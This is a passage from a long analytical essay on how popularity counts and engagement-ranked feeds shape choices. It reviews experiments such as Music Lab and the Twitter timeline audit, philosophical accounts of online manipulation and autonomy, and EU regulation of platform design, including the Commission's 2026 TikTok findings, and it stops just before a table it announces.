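Music Lab's main results concern downloads. People might have downloaded popular songs because the counts changed their opinion of the music, or because they tried those songs first and never reached the others. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and found that the counts affected which songs people sampled. Once people had listened to a song, its popularity made little difference to whether they downloaded it, so they apparently still judged the music for themselves.

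A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), supports this interpretation. Salganik and Watts let real popularity build up among some of their 12,207 participants, then reversed the download counts in some worlds, so that the most downloaded song swapped counts with the least downloaded, the second with the second from last, and so on. Most songs with inflated counts went on to attract more downloads than they otherwise would have, but the very best songs gradually recovered. People in the reversed worlds also downloaded fewer songs overall. If they had been taking their standards from the counts, they should have been just as happy with the songs that had been made to look popular.

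### Higher on the page, but no better

In the second version of Music Lab, count and position changed together, because the most popular songs had both the highest counts and the best positions. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) separated the two using screenshots of r/popular, a Reddit page that collects posts attracting a lot of attention.

The 585 participants, all American adults who had used Reddit, each saw three sets of ten posts. The researchers rotated the order of each set, so that every post appeared in every position for some participants. About half the participants saw how many upvotes and comments the posts had. Participants had two minutes to pick one to three posts they wanted to read more about. They then rated six posts, including their picks, for relevance, quality and whether the posts seemed exaggerated or misleading.

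The odds that someone would pick a post were about 40% lower when it was in the bottom half of the list than when it was at the top. The top position received 13.3% of all selections and the ninth received 8.2%. If position had not mattered, each would have received about 10%. Only 4.6% of people said that position had influenced them.

A post's position had no detectable effect on how good participants thought it was, so they probably did not take a high rank as a sign of quality. They may have read from the top and stopped when they had found enough. An engagement-ranked feed can therefore strongly influence what people read without making them think the first item is the best.

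Showing the upvotes and comments had no detectable effect on choices or ratings either, but this evidence is weaker. The counts raised the odds of selection by an estimated 14%, with a plausible range from a 23% fall to a 63% rise. Posts on r/popular are also all popular already, so users learn little from a high count. People probably rely on popularity more when they know little about what they are choosing. In Music Lab, participants at first saw only an unfamiliar band's name and a song title, so the count was the most informative thing on the page. On Reddit, participants could see a headline and often a picture.

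### When the number comes before the verdict

In other experiments, researchers show people a rating and then ask for their own. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues showed some participants an artificially high or low rating of a television programme, which supposedly came from a recommender system. All the participants then watched the programme and rated it immediately afterwards. Those who had seen a high rating rated it higher themselves. The effect depended on how reliable they thought the system was, so they weren't just repeating the last number they had seen.

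In a further study, participants read jokes for which researchers had raised or lowered the system's predicted ratings by various amounts. The more the researchers changed a prediction, the more participants' own ratings moved with it, and the relationship was roughly linear.

This comes closer to Nguyen's worry than Music Lab does, because the participants had just experienced the thing they were judging. But the results show a change in what people reported, which may not reflect a change in how much they enjoyed it. If someone finds a joke fairly funny and thinks either 3 or 4 stars would be reasonable, a displayed rating of 4.5 may lead her to choose 4 even though she laughed no more than she would have without seeing it.

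People have more reason to consult their own enjoyment when they are spending money. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), Adomavicius and colleagues assigned star ratings to songs at random and found that people would pay more for songs with higher ratings. A second study added deliberate errors to a real system's predictions and got similar results. A false rating can therefore affect how much people will spend as well as how many stars they give. However, most people are also unsure what a song is worth to them in cents, so a rating could change the price they name without changing how much they enjoy the song. To detect a change in enjoyment, researchers could record how much people laugh, or wait a few weeks and see which songs they play when no rating is visible.

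In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested how a single vote on a comment affects later votes. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments on a news site to receive one false upvote, one false downvote or no false vote. The first person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than an untouched comment, and these comments' final scores were 25% higher on average. Users tended to correct the false downvotes.

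People may vote on a public site to join in or to be kind, so a vote may not show what they privately think. The researchers attribute the herding partly to changed opinions and partly to more people voting. It appeared in subjects such as politics and business, but not in economics or general news. Whatever the voters privately thought, later readers saw a score that partly resulted from one random click, and that click would also have affected any ranking a platform trained on such votes.

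There is therefore strong evidence that scores and popularity counts change people's choices, and good evidence that they change what people say about things they have just seen or read. None of these experiments isolates a change in enjoyment. Most also involved brief encounters with unfamiliar material, whereas value capture is supposed to develop over months or years in areas people care about.

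### What likes teach people to post

People who post encounter scores more than most audiences do, because the scores are about them. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A Computational Reward Learning Account of Social Media Engagement*, analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and specialist discussion forums. They compared the timing of posts with models of how animals learn from rewards. An animal that has been getting food at a high rate has more to lose by waiting, so it responds sooner. Users likewise posted again sooner when they had been getting many likes. The researchers also controlled the number of likes in an online experiment with 176 people, which confirmed that likes caused the change.

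This shows that likes motivate people to post, but it provides little evidence about whether likes change what people post, which matters more for value capture. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied that question in *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks*, using software to identify outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Users whose outraged tweets had received more likes and shares than usual were more likely to express outrage later. In two experiments with 240 participants in total, people also learned from feedback to express more outrage.

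A scandal can anger a user and her followers at the same time, which could also explain the observational results. The experiments help to rule this out. But Brady and colleagues also found that users with ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage and were less sensitive to feedback on it. These users may have been following their group's customs, which they could have learned without any visible score.

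Sudden popularity seems to have a similar effect. Chan and colleagues cite work by Gurjar and others showing that people posted more often afterwards and made their new posts more like the ones that had succeeded.

This behaviour is what one would expect if value capture were common among people who post, but it can have other causes. Nguyen distinguishes three ways of relating to a score. Some users treat Twitter as a game and stop caring about the points when they log off. Others use likes as a means to an end, like a campaigner who needs an audience to get a law changed. Only those who adopt the score as a lasting goal are captured. Any of these users could learn that outrage gets shared and produce more of it. Even the game-player can do harm, since readers will take her fury as sincere.

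Researchers could try to tell these users apart by asking them to rate their own drafts before posting, then hiding all counts for a few months. A campaigner would look for other signs that she was reaching people. Someone who had treated the counts as a game would probably get bored and leave. A captured user might keep writing in the style that used to score well, and think her most popular old posts were her best work.

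Agreement with the crowd doesn't prove that a person has lost her own standards. A comedian who judges her jokes by the laughter they get may be learning what is funny, since jokes are mostly meant to make people laugh. But an article explaining why rents have risen can be excellent even if few people like it, so a writer who starts to judge such articles by their likes has more clearly replaced one standard with another.

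## The view that the wrong lies in how attention is steered

A salesman who tricks a customer into buying a car wrongs her even if the car is good. Some philosophers think platforms can wrong their users in a similar way. On this view, the wrong lies in how the platform gets a user to look and act, regardless of whether the feed changes her taste or whether she ends up glad of what she watched.

Anyone who holds this view has to explain which kinds of influence are wrong, since shop windows, books and friends all steer people's attention. Graff offers an invented case for comparing the answers. One evening Alice opens a social media site called Sharely and sees many photos of her friends at parties and clubs. She has spent all her free evenings at home recently, and she grows dissatisfied with her life. Then an advertisement for concert tickets appears. She clicks on it, finds a concert by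 a band she vaguely likes, asks her friend Brandon to come and buys two tickets.

Sharely trains its system to increase the time people spend on the site and the number of ads they click. The system has learned that people like Alice tend to click on ads for late-night events after seeing friends' photos of similar events, especially in the evening. Alice had meant to spend some of those evenings learning French.

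### Four accounts of manipulation

The philosopher Robert Noggle, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), treats manipulation as an attempt to lead someone away from the ideals that beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should respond to reasons, and emotions should suit the situation. The photos of Alice's friends are genuine, so she may not believe anything false. But a long run of them could make her feel that everyone else goes out every night, and her sudden wish to see a concert comes more from that feeling than from interest in the band. If an employee had arranged the photos to have this effect, Noggle would call it manipulation.

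However, the ideals that matter are the influencer's own. Suppose the employee sincerely thought that Alice had become a recluse and that the photos would help her see it. He would then believe he was moving her towards a fitting emotion, so he wouldn't be manipulating her, even though she would see the same photos and buy the same tickets. People often judge one another by their motives in this way, but if motives decide the matter, nobody can tell from a feed alone whether someone has manipulated its users.

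In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence on a person's decisions. A user might see photos and then an ad, but not why one follows the other. One of their examples is a leaked strategy document in which Facebook staff claimed that the company could work out when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "anxious". Facebook denied using this information to target ads.

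Manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, so labelling it wouldn't necessarily stop it. If Sharely printed under the ad, "People like you often click on this after seeing photos of parties," some users would scroll on, but others would still buy the tickets, because knowing where a feeling came from doesn't always get rid of it. People also manipulate each other openly offline, as when a friend sulks all week until Alice agrees to come to his party.

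Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) that manipulators are always careless but only sometimes hide what they do. On his account, someone manipulates Alice if he wants her to do something and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reason she has to do it. He needn't want to mislead her. The sulking friend is manipulative if he would sulk whether or not Alice had any reason to come. Sharely seems to be manipulative too, since its aim is clicks and it doesn't check whether Alice has a reason to go to the concert.

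This kind of carelessness is very common. A supermarket may play slow music because it makes shoppers linger, without caring whether they have reasons to buy more. Klenk could accept that this is trivial manipulation, but then calling something manipulative would no longer show that it is seriously wrong.

These accounts all require a manipulator with some state of mind, even if it is only indifference. Jessica Pepp and her co-authors drop this requirement in *Manipulative Machines* (2022). They propose that an influence can be manipulative only if it occurs partly because it tends to have the effect it does. The sequence on Sharely meets this condition, because the system learned to show it from the clicks it produced. Suppose instead that Brandon had happened to message Alice an invitation to the same concert just after she saw the photos. He would have sent the message whatever her mood,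 so its effect on someone in that mood doesn't explain why he sent it, and he hasn't manipulated her.

| Account | Sharely's sequence | Brandon's chance message | The sulking friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noggle | Only if someone meant to lead Alice astray | No | Yes, if he thinks she has no cause to feel guilty |
| Susser and co-authors | Only if someone meant to hide the influence | No | No |
| Klenk | Yes, if Sharely is indifferent to her reasons | No | Yes, if he is indifferent to her reasons |
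| Pepp and co-authors | Meets the condition | No | Meets the condition, if he sulks because it works |

The condition that Pepp and her co-authors propose is necessary for manipulation but not sufficient. A doctor who draws a diagram because diagrams tend to help patients understand is not manipulating them. So Pepp and her co-authors also need to say which effects are bad.

Graff thinks their proposal is a step in the right direction, but objects that it is often impossible to explain why a large neural network produced a particular feed. This seems too pessimistic. Engineers can test whether a pairing exists because it gets clicks without tracing the network's calculations. For example, they could check whether concert ads follow party photos more often than expected by chance, then retrain the system without rewarding ad clicks and see whether the pattern fades.

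A harder problem is that real platforms tend to use separate systems for posts and ads, as Graff acknowledges. The photos might be at the top of the feed because friends' photos get likes, while the ad system has only learned to detect evenings when Alice is restless. Sharely would then be exploiting her mood, but the mood would be a by-product of a post-ranking system built for another purpose.

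### Who intended it?

Graff's main objection to the older accounts is that they require an intention that perhaps nobody at Sharely had. The company itself might have had it, but philosophers disagree about whether companies can have intentions of their own, and many who study group intentions think these are nothing more than the intentions of individual members. Someone might infer a company's intentions from its decisions and public statements, but companies control their statements carefully, and the statements are often vague. For example, Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen found evidence of a manipulative intention in Google's advice to app developers to "consider multiple monetization models". Graff replies that this advice shows a wish to make money, but not how Google means to influence anyone.

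Individual employees are no easier to blame. One engineer might have chosen to reward the system for ad clicks, another might have added the time of day to the data, and a manager might have set a revenue target. They could all have done this without foreseeing that the system would learn to follow party photos with concert ads. The remaining candidate is the algorithm, but Graff thinks critics of platforms shouldn't rest their case on the disputed claim that algorithms have intentions.

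The objection is strongest against Noggle's account, which requires an aim that Sharely's staff could honestly deny having. It is weaker against Klenk's, because a company that trains its system on clicks plainly wants clicks, and what it doesn't measure shows its indifference to people's reasons. Juries also attribute intentions to companies, as one did in *K.G.M. v. Meta*. But a general intention to keep people on a site is much less specific than an intention to make Alice feel lonely so that she will buy a ticket.

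The position would also change if someone at Sharely discovered the pattern. An analyst might report that the ads do best with users who have just become unhappy, and the company might decide to leave the system alone. Its managers could then no longer claim that they didn't know what they were profiting from.

### A risk to autonomy

Graff proposes setting intentions aside and treating the wrong as a kind of negligence. If a housing company neglects a building and it collapses on the tenants, the company has wronged them whatever it intended. Similarly, Graff argues that online influence that predictably puts people's autonomy at risk is wrong if the influencer could refrain from it and nothing outweighs the wrong.

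Autonomy here means being at least partly the author of one's own life. Graff gives two conditions for it. First, a person must be able to act for good reasons. If she goes to a dentist to relieve her toothache, but the dentist bribed his way through dental school and can't treat her, she has acted on something that only looked like a good reason. A feed can cause similar mistakes by presenting false news as true. It can also weaken the skills people need to recognise good reasons, such as concentration.

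Second, a person's decisions must fit together with her commitments and plans. Alice may have good reasons both to go to a concert and to study French, but once she has decided to learn French, her reasons to study carry extra weight because the project is now hers. A feed can tempt her with reasons that seem strong only while a mood lasts. If this happens often enough, she may start to doubt that she is someone who cares about languages.

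Missing one evening of French hardly affects Alice's autonomy. But suppose she keeps three evenings a week free for it, and Sharely draws her away from a third of them. Over a year she will miss 52 of 156 sessions. She may have had a decent reason to go out each time, and still find at the end of the year that she spent those evenings on things she never decided to care about.

The second condition also explains why greater openness might not be enough. Graff imagines Sharely telling Alice that her activity suggests an interest in livelier evenings. If she thinks it over and agrees, she acts for a reason she has examined, but may still be abandoning her plan because of a passing mood.

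People also exploit one another's moods for good purposes. Noggle gives the example of someone who vividly describes starving children to make him sad enough to take their suffering seriously. Graff changes the example so that Noggle has limited money for charity and, after long thought, has decided to give it to nature conservation. An acquaintance who knows this and describes the children anyway is harder to defend.

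Sharely can't know everyone's commitments. Graff argues that its system exploits users' moods whenever doing so raises the metrics it learns from, and that it can detect those moods from signs most people would miss, such as scrolling and cursor movements. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the reasons it made vivid to Alice were usually the ones that mattered to her plans.

Nys and Engelen object that people often act irrationally even without platforms' influence, so nobody can assume that Alice would otherwise have chosen autonomously. Graff answers that autonomy comes in degrees and that a company can be at fault for creating a risk even if nobody can prove harm in a particular case. An employer who exposes workers to asbestos wrongs them even if they never get cancer.

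The argument lacks a measure of risk. Researchers have measured how much asbestos increases the risk of cancer, but nobody has a similar figure for how often feeds draw people away from their commitments. Graff presents the examples as illustrations, leaves a full review of the evidence to others, and describes findings on social media and self-esteem as somewhat inconclusive. The phone-limit experiment by Allcott and colleagues helps somewhat, but its participants' self-control problems varied so much that a feed that threatens one user's autonomy may barely affect another's.

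### Magazines, billboards and friends

Ordinary advertising is a good test for the autonomy-risk view, because most people tolerate it. A billboard outside Alice's language school might tempt her to skip a class for a concert, but the risk to her plans is small because the billboard is the same for everyone who walks past and can't respond to her mood.

A magazine that prints diet advertisements beside photographs of very thin models is a closer match. It makes readers feel bad about themselves and then sells them a remedy, much as Sharely does. Its editors can't tell which readers are having a bad day and don't rearrange the pages for each of them, so the magazine probably does less damage per reader. But if Sharely's practice is wrong because it creates an avoidable risk, the magazine's is wrong too, to a lesser degree. Defenders of advertising may take this as a reason to reject Graff's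 view, but it could equally be a reason to think that critics of those magazines had a point.

Cases involving friends are harder for Graff's view. Brandon's chance message isn't wrong on this view, because he couldn't have predicted that it would reach Alice at a weak moment. But if he had noticed that she agrees to anything after an hour on Sharely, timing his invitation accordingly would seem shabby, even if he did it only once. Graff's account gives little reason to object, since a single evening makes almost no difference to how far Alice runs her own life. Noggle and Klenk have a better explanation, which is that Brandon is treating her decision as something to get around.

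Graff doesn't claim that risks to autonomy account for all the harm, and remains neutral on whether such influence counts as manipulation. An approach based on risk can therefore be combined with one based on the manipulator's attitude. Risk seems more useful for judging a system with millions of users and no clear author, while a manipulator's attitude matters more between two people who know each other.

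### What a feed can tell people about themselves

Feeds sometimes disrupt people's plans in ways those people later welcome. Brown discusses this in relation to authenticity, which Brown takes to have at least two parts. A person's everyday desires should match the ones she endorses on reflection, and she should understand herself well enough to know which those are. In Brown's example, a lawyer chose her career to please her parents but really wants to paint. To live authentically, she has to recognise this and act on it.

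Brown thinks the design of feeds makes them do badly on the first part, because behaviour is a poor guide to second-order desires. Even a well-meaning company with the same data would make similar mistakes. *Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement* (2023) raises the stronger possibility that recommenders prevent people from forming second-order desires at all.

Brown's examples of self-understanding count against that stronger claim. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, noticed that Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and that Spotify had offered her a playlist described as "sapphic". This helped her realise that she was bisexual. Friends and relatives often help people understand themselves, and Brown thinks a feed can too, partly because it draws on behaviour that people wouldn't think to mention to a friend.

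In *Listening to Algorithms* (2024), the philosopher Casey Doyle objects to letting software settle questions about one's own mind. A wristband might tell its wearer from her tone of voice that she is angry. But it relies on generalisations about other people, whereas what she believes and wants is up to her. Brown replies that the recommendations prompted a question, which House then answered for herself rather than simply accepting a verdict.

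Some invented numbers support this reply. Suppose that 5% of a service's users are bisexual, and that it recommends many such series to 80% of them and to 20% of everyone else. The chance that a user who gets these recommendations is bisexual is then

$$
\frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.04}{0.23} \approx 17\%.
$$

The recommendations more than triple the probability, which may be enough to make someone wonder, but it is still much more likely that she isn't bisexual.

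Users don't know these rates, and they may misunderstand why they are seeing something. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim from a conservative family who lives in Whitechapel, a part of London where many Muslims live. Her feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she is behaving like one, so she sees less of her relatives and more of her progressive friends. But the system may have chosen the posts because of her location. Farah has distanced herself from her family to correct behaviour she may never have shown.

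Brown therefore wants platforms to explain what they mean by "users like you" and give people more control over what they see. These aims can conflict. If House had chosen every playlist herself, she would probably never have asked for a sapphic one. Brown suggests that a system could tell people which groups their behaviour resembles, then ask whether they want to see more of what those groups enjoy.

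House's experience also shows that the coherence Graff values can't mean always sticking to old plans. Graff agrees that autonomous people revise their commitments as they learn more. It is hard to distinguish a feed that gives someone a reason to think again from one that wears down her resistance. One sign is whether she still endorses the change once the mood has passed. House did, but Alice may regret the tickets the next morning.

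### The ethics of attention

Some writers think attention deserves moral concern in its own right. In *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018), James Williams, a former Google strategist, asks readers to imagine a satnav that keeps taking them somewhere they didn't ask to go. They would soon throw it away. Williams thinks people tolerate something similar in technologies that steer them towards engagement when they have other goals.

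He distinguishes three kinds of attention that these technologies can disrupt. "Spotlight" is the attention a person needs for an immediate task. Alice loses it when she opens Sharely to check the time of her French class and looks up twenty minutes later. "Starlight" is the attention that lets people follow their longer-term goals and values. Alice loses it if she gradually stops living like someone who is learning a language. "Daylight" is the capacity to reflect and decide what goals to have. Losing it would be worst, because she might no longer be able to tell that anything was wrong.

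The satnav comparison is weak because drivers enter a destination, whereas someone waiting for a bus may open Instagram with no goal except to be less bored. A feed can hardly divert her from a goal she doesn't have, so Williams's argument is most convincing about users who came to do something in particular. There is also little evidence so far for a loss of daylight. Allcott and colleagues found that people concentrated better when they cut their phone use, but this is only slight support, since concentration is just one part of being able to reflect on one's life.

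Sebastian Watzl argues in *The Ethics of Attention* (2022) that philosophers should study norms for attention as they already study norms for belief and action. He understands attention as the way a mind gives some things priority over others. People criticise each other for these priorities. For example, a man who meets a surgeon and thinks all evening about her looks may believe nothing false and say nothing rude, but he is giving her looks too much weight.

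This helps to explain what could be wrong with Alice's feed even if every photo is accurate and her friends really are having fun. The feed gives their parties more weight than they deserve in her picture of how people live, and fact-checking would not correct that. But somebody has to decide how much weight the parties deserve, and a critic may simply be applying his own tastes. Appealing to Alice's own priorities is safer, though it brings the argument back to autonomy.

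Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez argue in *Ethics of the Attention Economy* (2021) that social media companies wrong people by addicting them, because this harms users in a way that is both demeaning and exploitative. They think addictive social media raises moral problems that cigarettes do not. A cigarette is the same for every smoker, but a feed adapts to each user, using her own behaviour to keep her on it.

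People can benefit from a deal and still be exploited, so the charge of exploitation survives the objection that many users gain from social media overall. A boat owner who demands a drowning man's life savings to pull him out exploits him, even though the man is better off than if the boat had rowed past. The objection that most users aren't addicts matters more. In Allcott and colleagues' study, self-control problems added very little to some participants' phone use, and "addiction" is the wrong word for that. The charge applies much more clearly to the minority who lost the most time.

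Clinton Castro and Adam Pham, in *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?* (2020), assess the whole market in which companies offer free services and sell their users' attention to advertisers. They borrow a test from the philosopher Debra Satz, who used it to explain what is wrong with trades such as the sale of kidneys. A market may be noxious if the people in it understand too little about what they are agreeing to, if it exploits their vulnerability, or if it does serious harm to individuals or to society. Castro and Pham think the market for attention has these features. It is certainly hard for a user to know how much time she is giving up, since she hasn't yet spent it.

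However, commercial television and free newspapers have sold attention for decades, and few people would class them with kidney sales. Castro and Pham can answer that feeds are personal and much harder to put down. But the payment model can't be the whole problem, because Netflix charged subscribers long before it carried advertisements and still worked to keep them watching. Replacing ads with subscriptions would also shut out people who couldn't afford them. Nor does Satz's test require a ban, since regulation can often remove what makes a market noxious.

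### Where EU law draws the line

The European Union has tried to write some of these distinctions into law. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if certain conditions are met. The techniques must materially distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related rule covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

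The distortion can be either the system's objective or its effect. This partly avoids Graff's problem about intentions, but the word "purposefully" brings some of it back. Alice's case would almost certainly not meet the test anyway, because an unwanted concert ticket isn't significant harm. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves manipulation. So the EU's lawmakers tolerate much of what Graff's view would condemn.

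The Digital Services Act has a lower threshold because it doesn't require significant harm. Article 25 bars online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. But its examples concern choices on a screen, such as making one button more prominent or making a service harder to leave than to join. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 25 also leaves out practices that existing consumer and data-protection law covers. A targeted ad for concert tickets might well fall under those laws instead.

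Article 38 gives users a choice without specifying which influences are wrong. It applies to the largest platforms, and Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, summarises it as a duty to offer at least one option that is "not based on profiling". A user who picks that option might see posts in date order. Alice's friends would still post photos of their parties, but the system would no longer use a profile of her to rank posts.

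An option like this is of little use if it is hard to find or keeps switching itself off. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court over this under the Digital Services Act. According to its *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), the court ordered Meta to let users switch easily between feeds and to remember their choice when they close the app. An appeal court upheld the order and doubled the penalty for ignoring it. Two months after many users had received the changes, at least 4% still saw the old design, but by August 2026 Meta seemed to be complying. Meta has since taken the case to the highest court. Peers notes that EU case law has not yet established whether private parties can enforce the Act in this way.

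The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, has based its main challenge to engagement ranking on Articles 34 and 35. These require such platforms to assess the serious risks their systems create, including risks to mental well-being, and to take effective steps against them. On 6 November 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken both rules. Its press release, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, describes "rabbit holes" in which the feed recommends more and more videos about sadness, isolation or body image to users who show interest in them. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

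TikTok had already identified the problem in its own risk report. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) points out that the company uses software to break up runs of similar videos but doesn't say how many it allows in a row. To show that the remaining risk was only "medium", TikTok cited its removal of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But removing those videos doesn't prevent rabbit holes, which can consist entirely of videos that TikTok permits.

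The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users say they prefer and to stop relying on viewing time, according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of TikTok's annual revenue.

This approach resembles Graff's in that the Commission doesn't have to prove that anyone at TikTok intended to harm users. But the harm it alleges is to mental health. If TikTok's feed kept Alice from her French with hundreds of cheerful cooking videos, Graff would see a risk to her autonomy, while the Commission's case about rabbit holes wouldn't cover it.

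In an earlier finding that comes closer, the Commission provisionally concluded in February 2026 that TikTok's endless scrolling could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). It has since made a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. The Commission's first final decision under the Act, a €120 million fine on X, did involve deceptive design, but the deception lay in selling blue ticks that users could mistake for proof of identity. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the American government will support Musk's attempt to overturn the fine.

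On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a further law, the Digital Fairness Act. It would extend a ban much like the one in Article 25 to every business with an online interface, filling the gap left by that article's exclusions. It would also require businesses to let consumers turn off features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it.

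Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it still leaves too much of the work to users. How much this matters depends on how easy the controls are to find and use, since people often ignore the ones they already have. Even a well-designed switch for turning off infinite scroll would only partly help Alice. It might shorten her evenings on Sharely, but the concert ad could still appear just after the photos.

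## Do people value what engagement ranking selects?

In early 2023, Twitter users could choose between a timeline that ranked tweets by predicted engagement and one that showed tweets from the accounts they followed, newest first. In Twitter's own randomised tests, people had spent more time on the site with the engagement timeline. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether people also preferred the tweets that timeline selected.

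### The Twitter audit

The researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each participant's engagement timeline and covered the page so that the participant couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then went through both sets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions the author seemed to express, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

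The chronological timeline is a useful comparison because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows many angry accounts will see angry tweets in either timeline, so any extra anger in the engagement timeline must come from the algorithm.

| Engagement timeline compared with chronological (standard deviations) | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---:|---:|
| User wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |
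| Anger the author seemed to express | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the user felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |

The differences in the first row are small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, users would rate a random tweet from the engagement timeline above a random tweet from the chronological one about 52% of the time, or about 45% of the time for political tweets. The algorithm also picked more partisan tweets and more attacks on the user's political opponents, and users felt worse about those opponents after reading the tweets it picked.

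The result for political tweets supports the view that feeds exploit impulse. The political tweets the algorithm selected made people angrier, and people were less keen to see more of them, yet the algorithm's timeline kept people on the site longer.

People rated engagement ranking's choices slightly better overall, when they should have rated them worse if it worked mainly by exploiting impulse. The engagement timeline also made people feel more of all four emotions in the survey, including happiness and anger. The researchers had expected it to make people happier and less angry, because companies keep the designs that bring users back. Some users may well want a timeline that makes them laugh and occasionally makes them furious.

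The overall result also gives little support to defenders of engagement-ranked feeds. Sorting tweets by time ignores how good they are and who is reading. Twitter's algorithm drew on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, so if engagement were a good guide to what people want, we would expect the algorithm to beat chronological order by much more.

The audit could also have missed some of the harm. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users lose out by staying too long, and a person could be happy with each of 200 tweets but wish she had stopped after 30. The audit's participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the audit covers only the algorithm as it was in February 2023.

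### A timeline built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to simulate a third timeline. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, −1 if she didn't and 0 if she was indifferent. The ten highest-scoring of about twenty tweets made up her "stated preference" timeline.

This timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than the engagement timeline. It was also less partisan, almost entirely because it showed users fewer tweets from their political opponents. A Democrat, for example, would see fewer Republicans attacking Democrats but about as many Democrats attacking Republicans.

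Ranking by considered judgement rather than impulse may not always make a feed less biased. In the Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, the feed favoured people of the user's own race more than the user's stated preferences did. On Twitter, people's stated preferences favoured their own political side more than the algorithm did. Many people apparently endorse political loyalty when asked, so a feed that followed their considered preferences might be more one-sided than the current one. Users may not see this as a problem, but it could harm public debate.

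A small change to the scoring reduced the problem. Many tweets tie because there are only three possible scores. If a user wants more of seven tweets, is indifferent to eight and rejects five, the timeline includes the seven and fills its three remaining places from the eight. The original method picked those three at random. When the researchers instead broke ties in favour of tweets less hostile to the other side, the timeline contained much less hostility and no longer increased exposure to the user's own side.

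The pool of tweets was also very limited. The engagement algorithm had chosen about half of them, so the pool may have contained few polite tweets from political opponents. A platform could search a far larger pool for tweets by conservatives that progressives would be glad to read.

Kim and colleagues found less of a conflict between stated preferences and political variety. They asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to build a news feed for an invented person, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, from 15 real Facebook posts. Their feeds had more trustworthy sources near the top than a feed ranked by engagement counts, and were about as politically balanced. Perhaps people building a feed for someone else think about what a good feed should contain, whereas Twitter users deciding about their own feeds think about what they would enjoy.

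The participants also found the feeds they had made more satisfying than the engagement-ranked one. But people tend to like things they have made, and the other feed wasn't personalised.

In an earlier part of the study, participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react instinctively. They engaged about as much with outlets rated low in reliability as with those rated high. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed, and gave significantly more to the outlets rated high in reliability.

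This study shows that the two measures can differ, but not how often they do on a real platform. The timer and the instruction to act on instinct probably widened the gap. The researchers also excluded people who showed no gap. To count as having one, a person had to engage with low-quality news and then give that type of content one coin or less. Ten coins split evenly among eight posts is only 1.25 each, so someone who liked everything equally could easily have qualified.

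### Recommending what people would ideally read

Nobody used the new timeline in the Twitter simulation, but Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) gave people recommendations based on different targets and recorded how they reacted (*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*).

The researchers first showed 898 people posts about 52 news articles. For each article, people said how much they actually wanted to read it and how much they would ideally want to. They also said how inclined they were to read it now or save it for later. The researchers then trained one model on these data to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

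In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to 42 of the posts. The models used those responses to predict which of the other ten articles each person would most want to read, actually or ideally. Participants randomly received one model's top choice or a random article. The table covers 2,504 people for whom the models disagreed. All of them eventually read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it. Every row except the first shows average answers on a seven-point scale.

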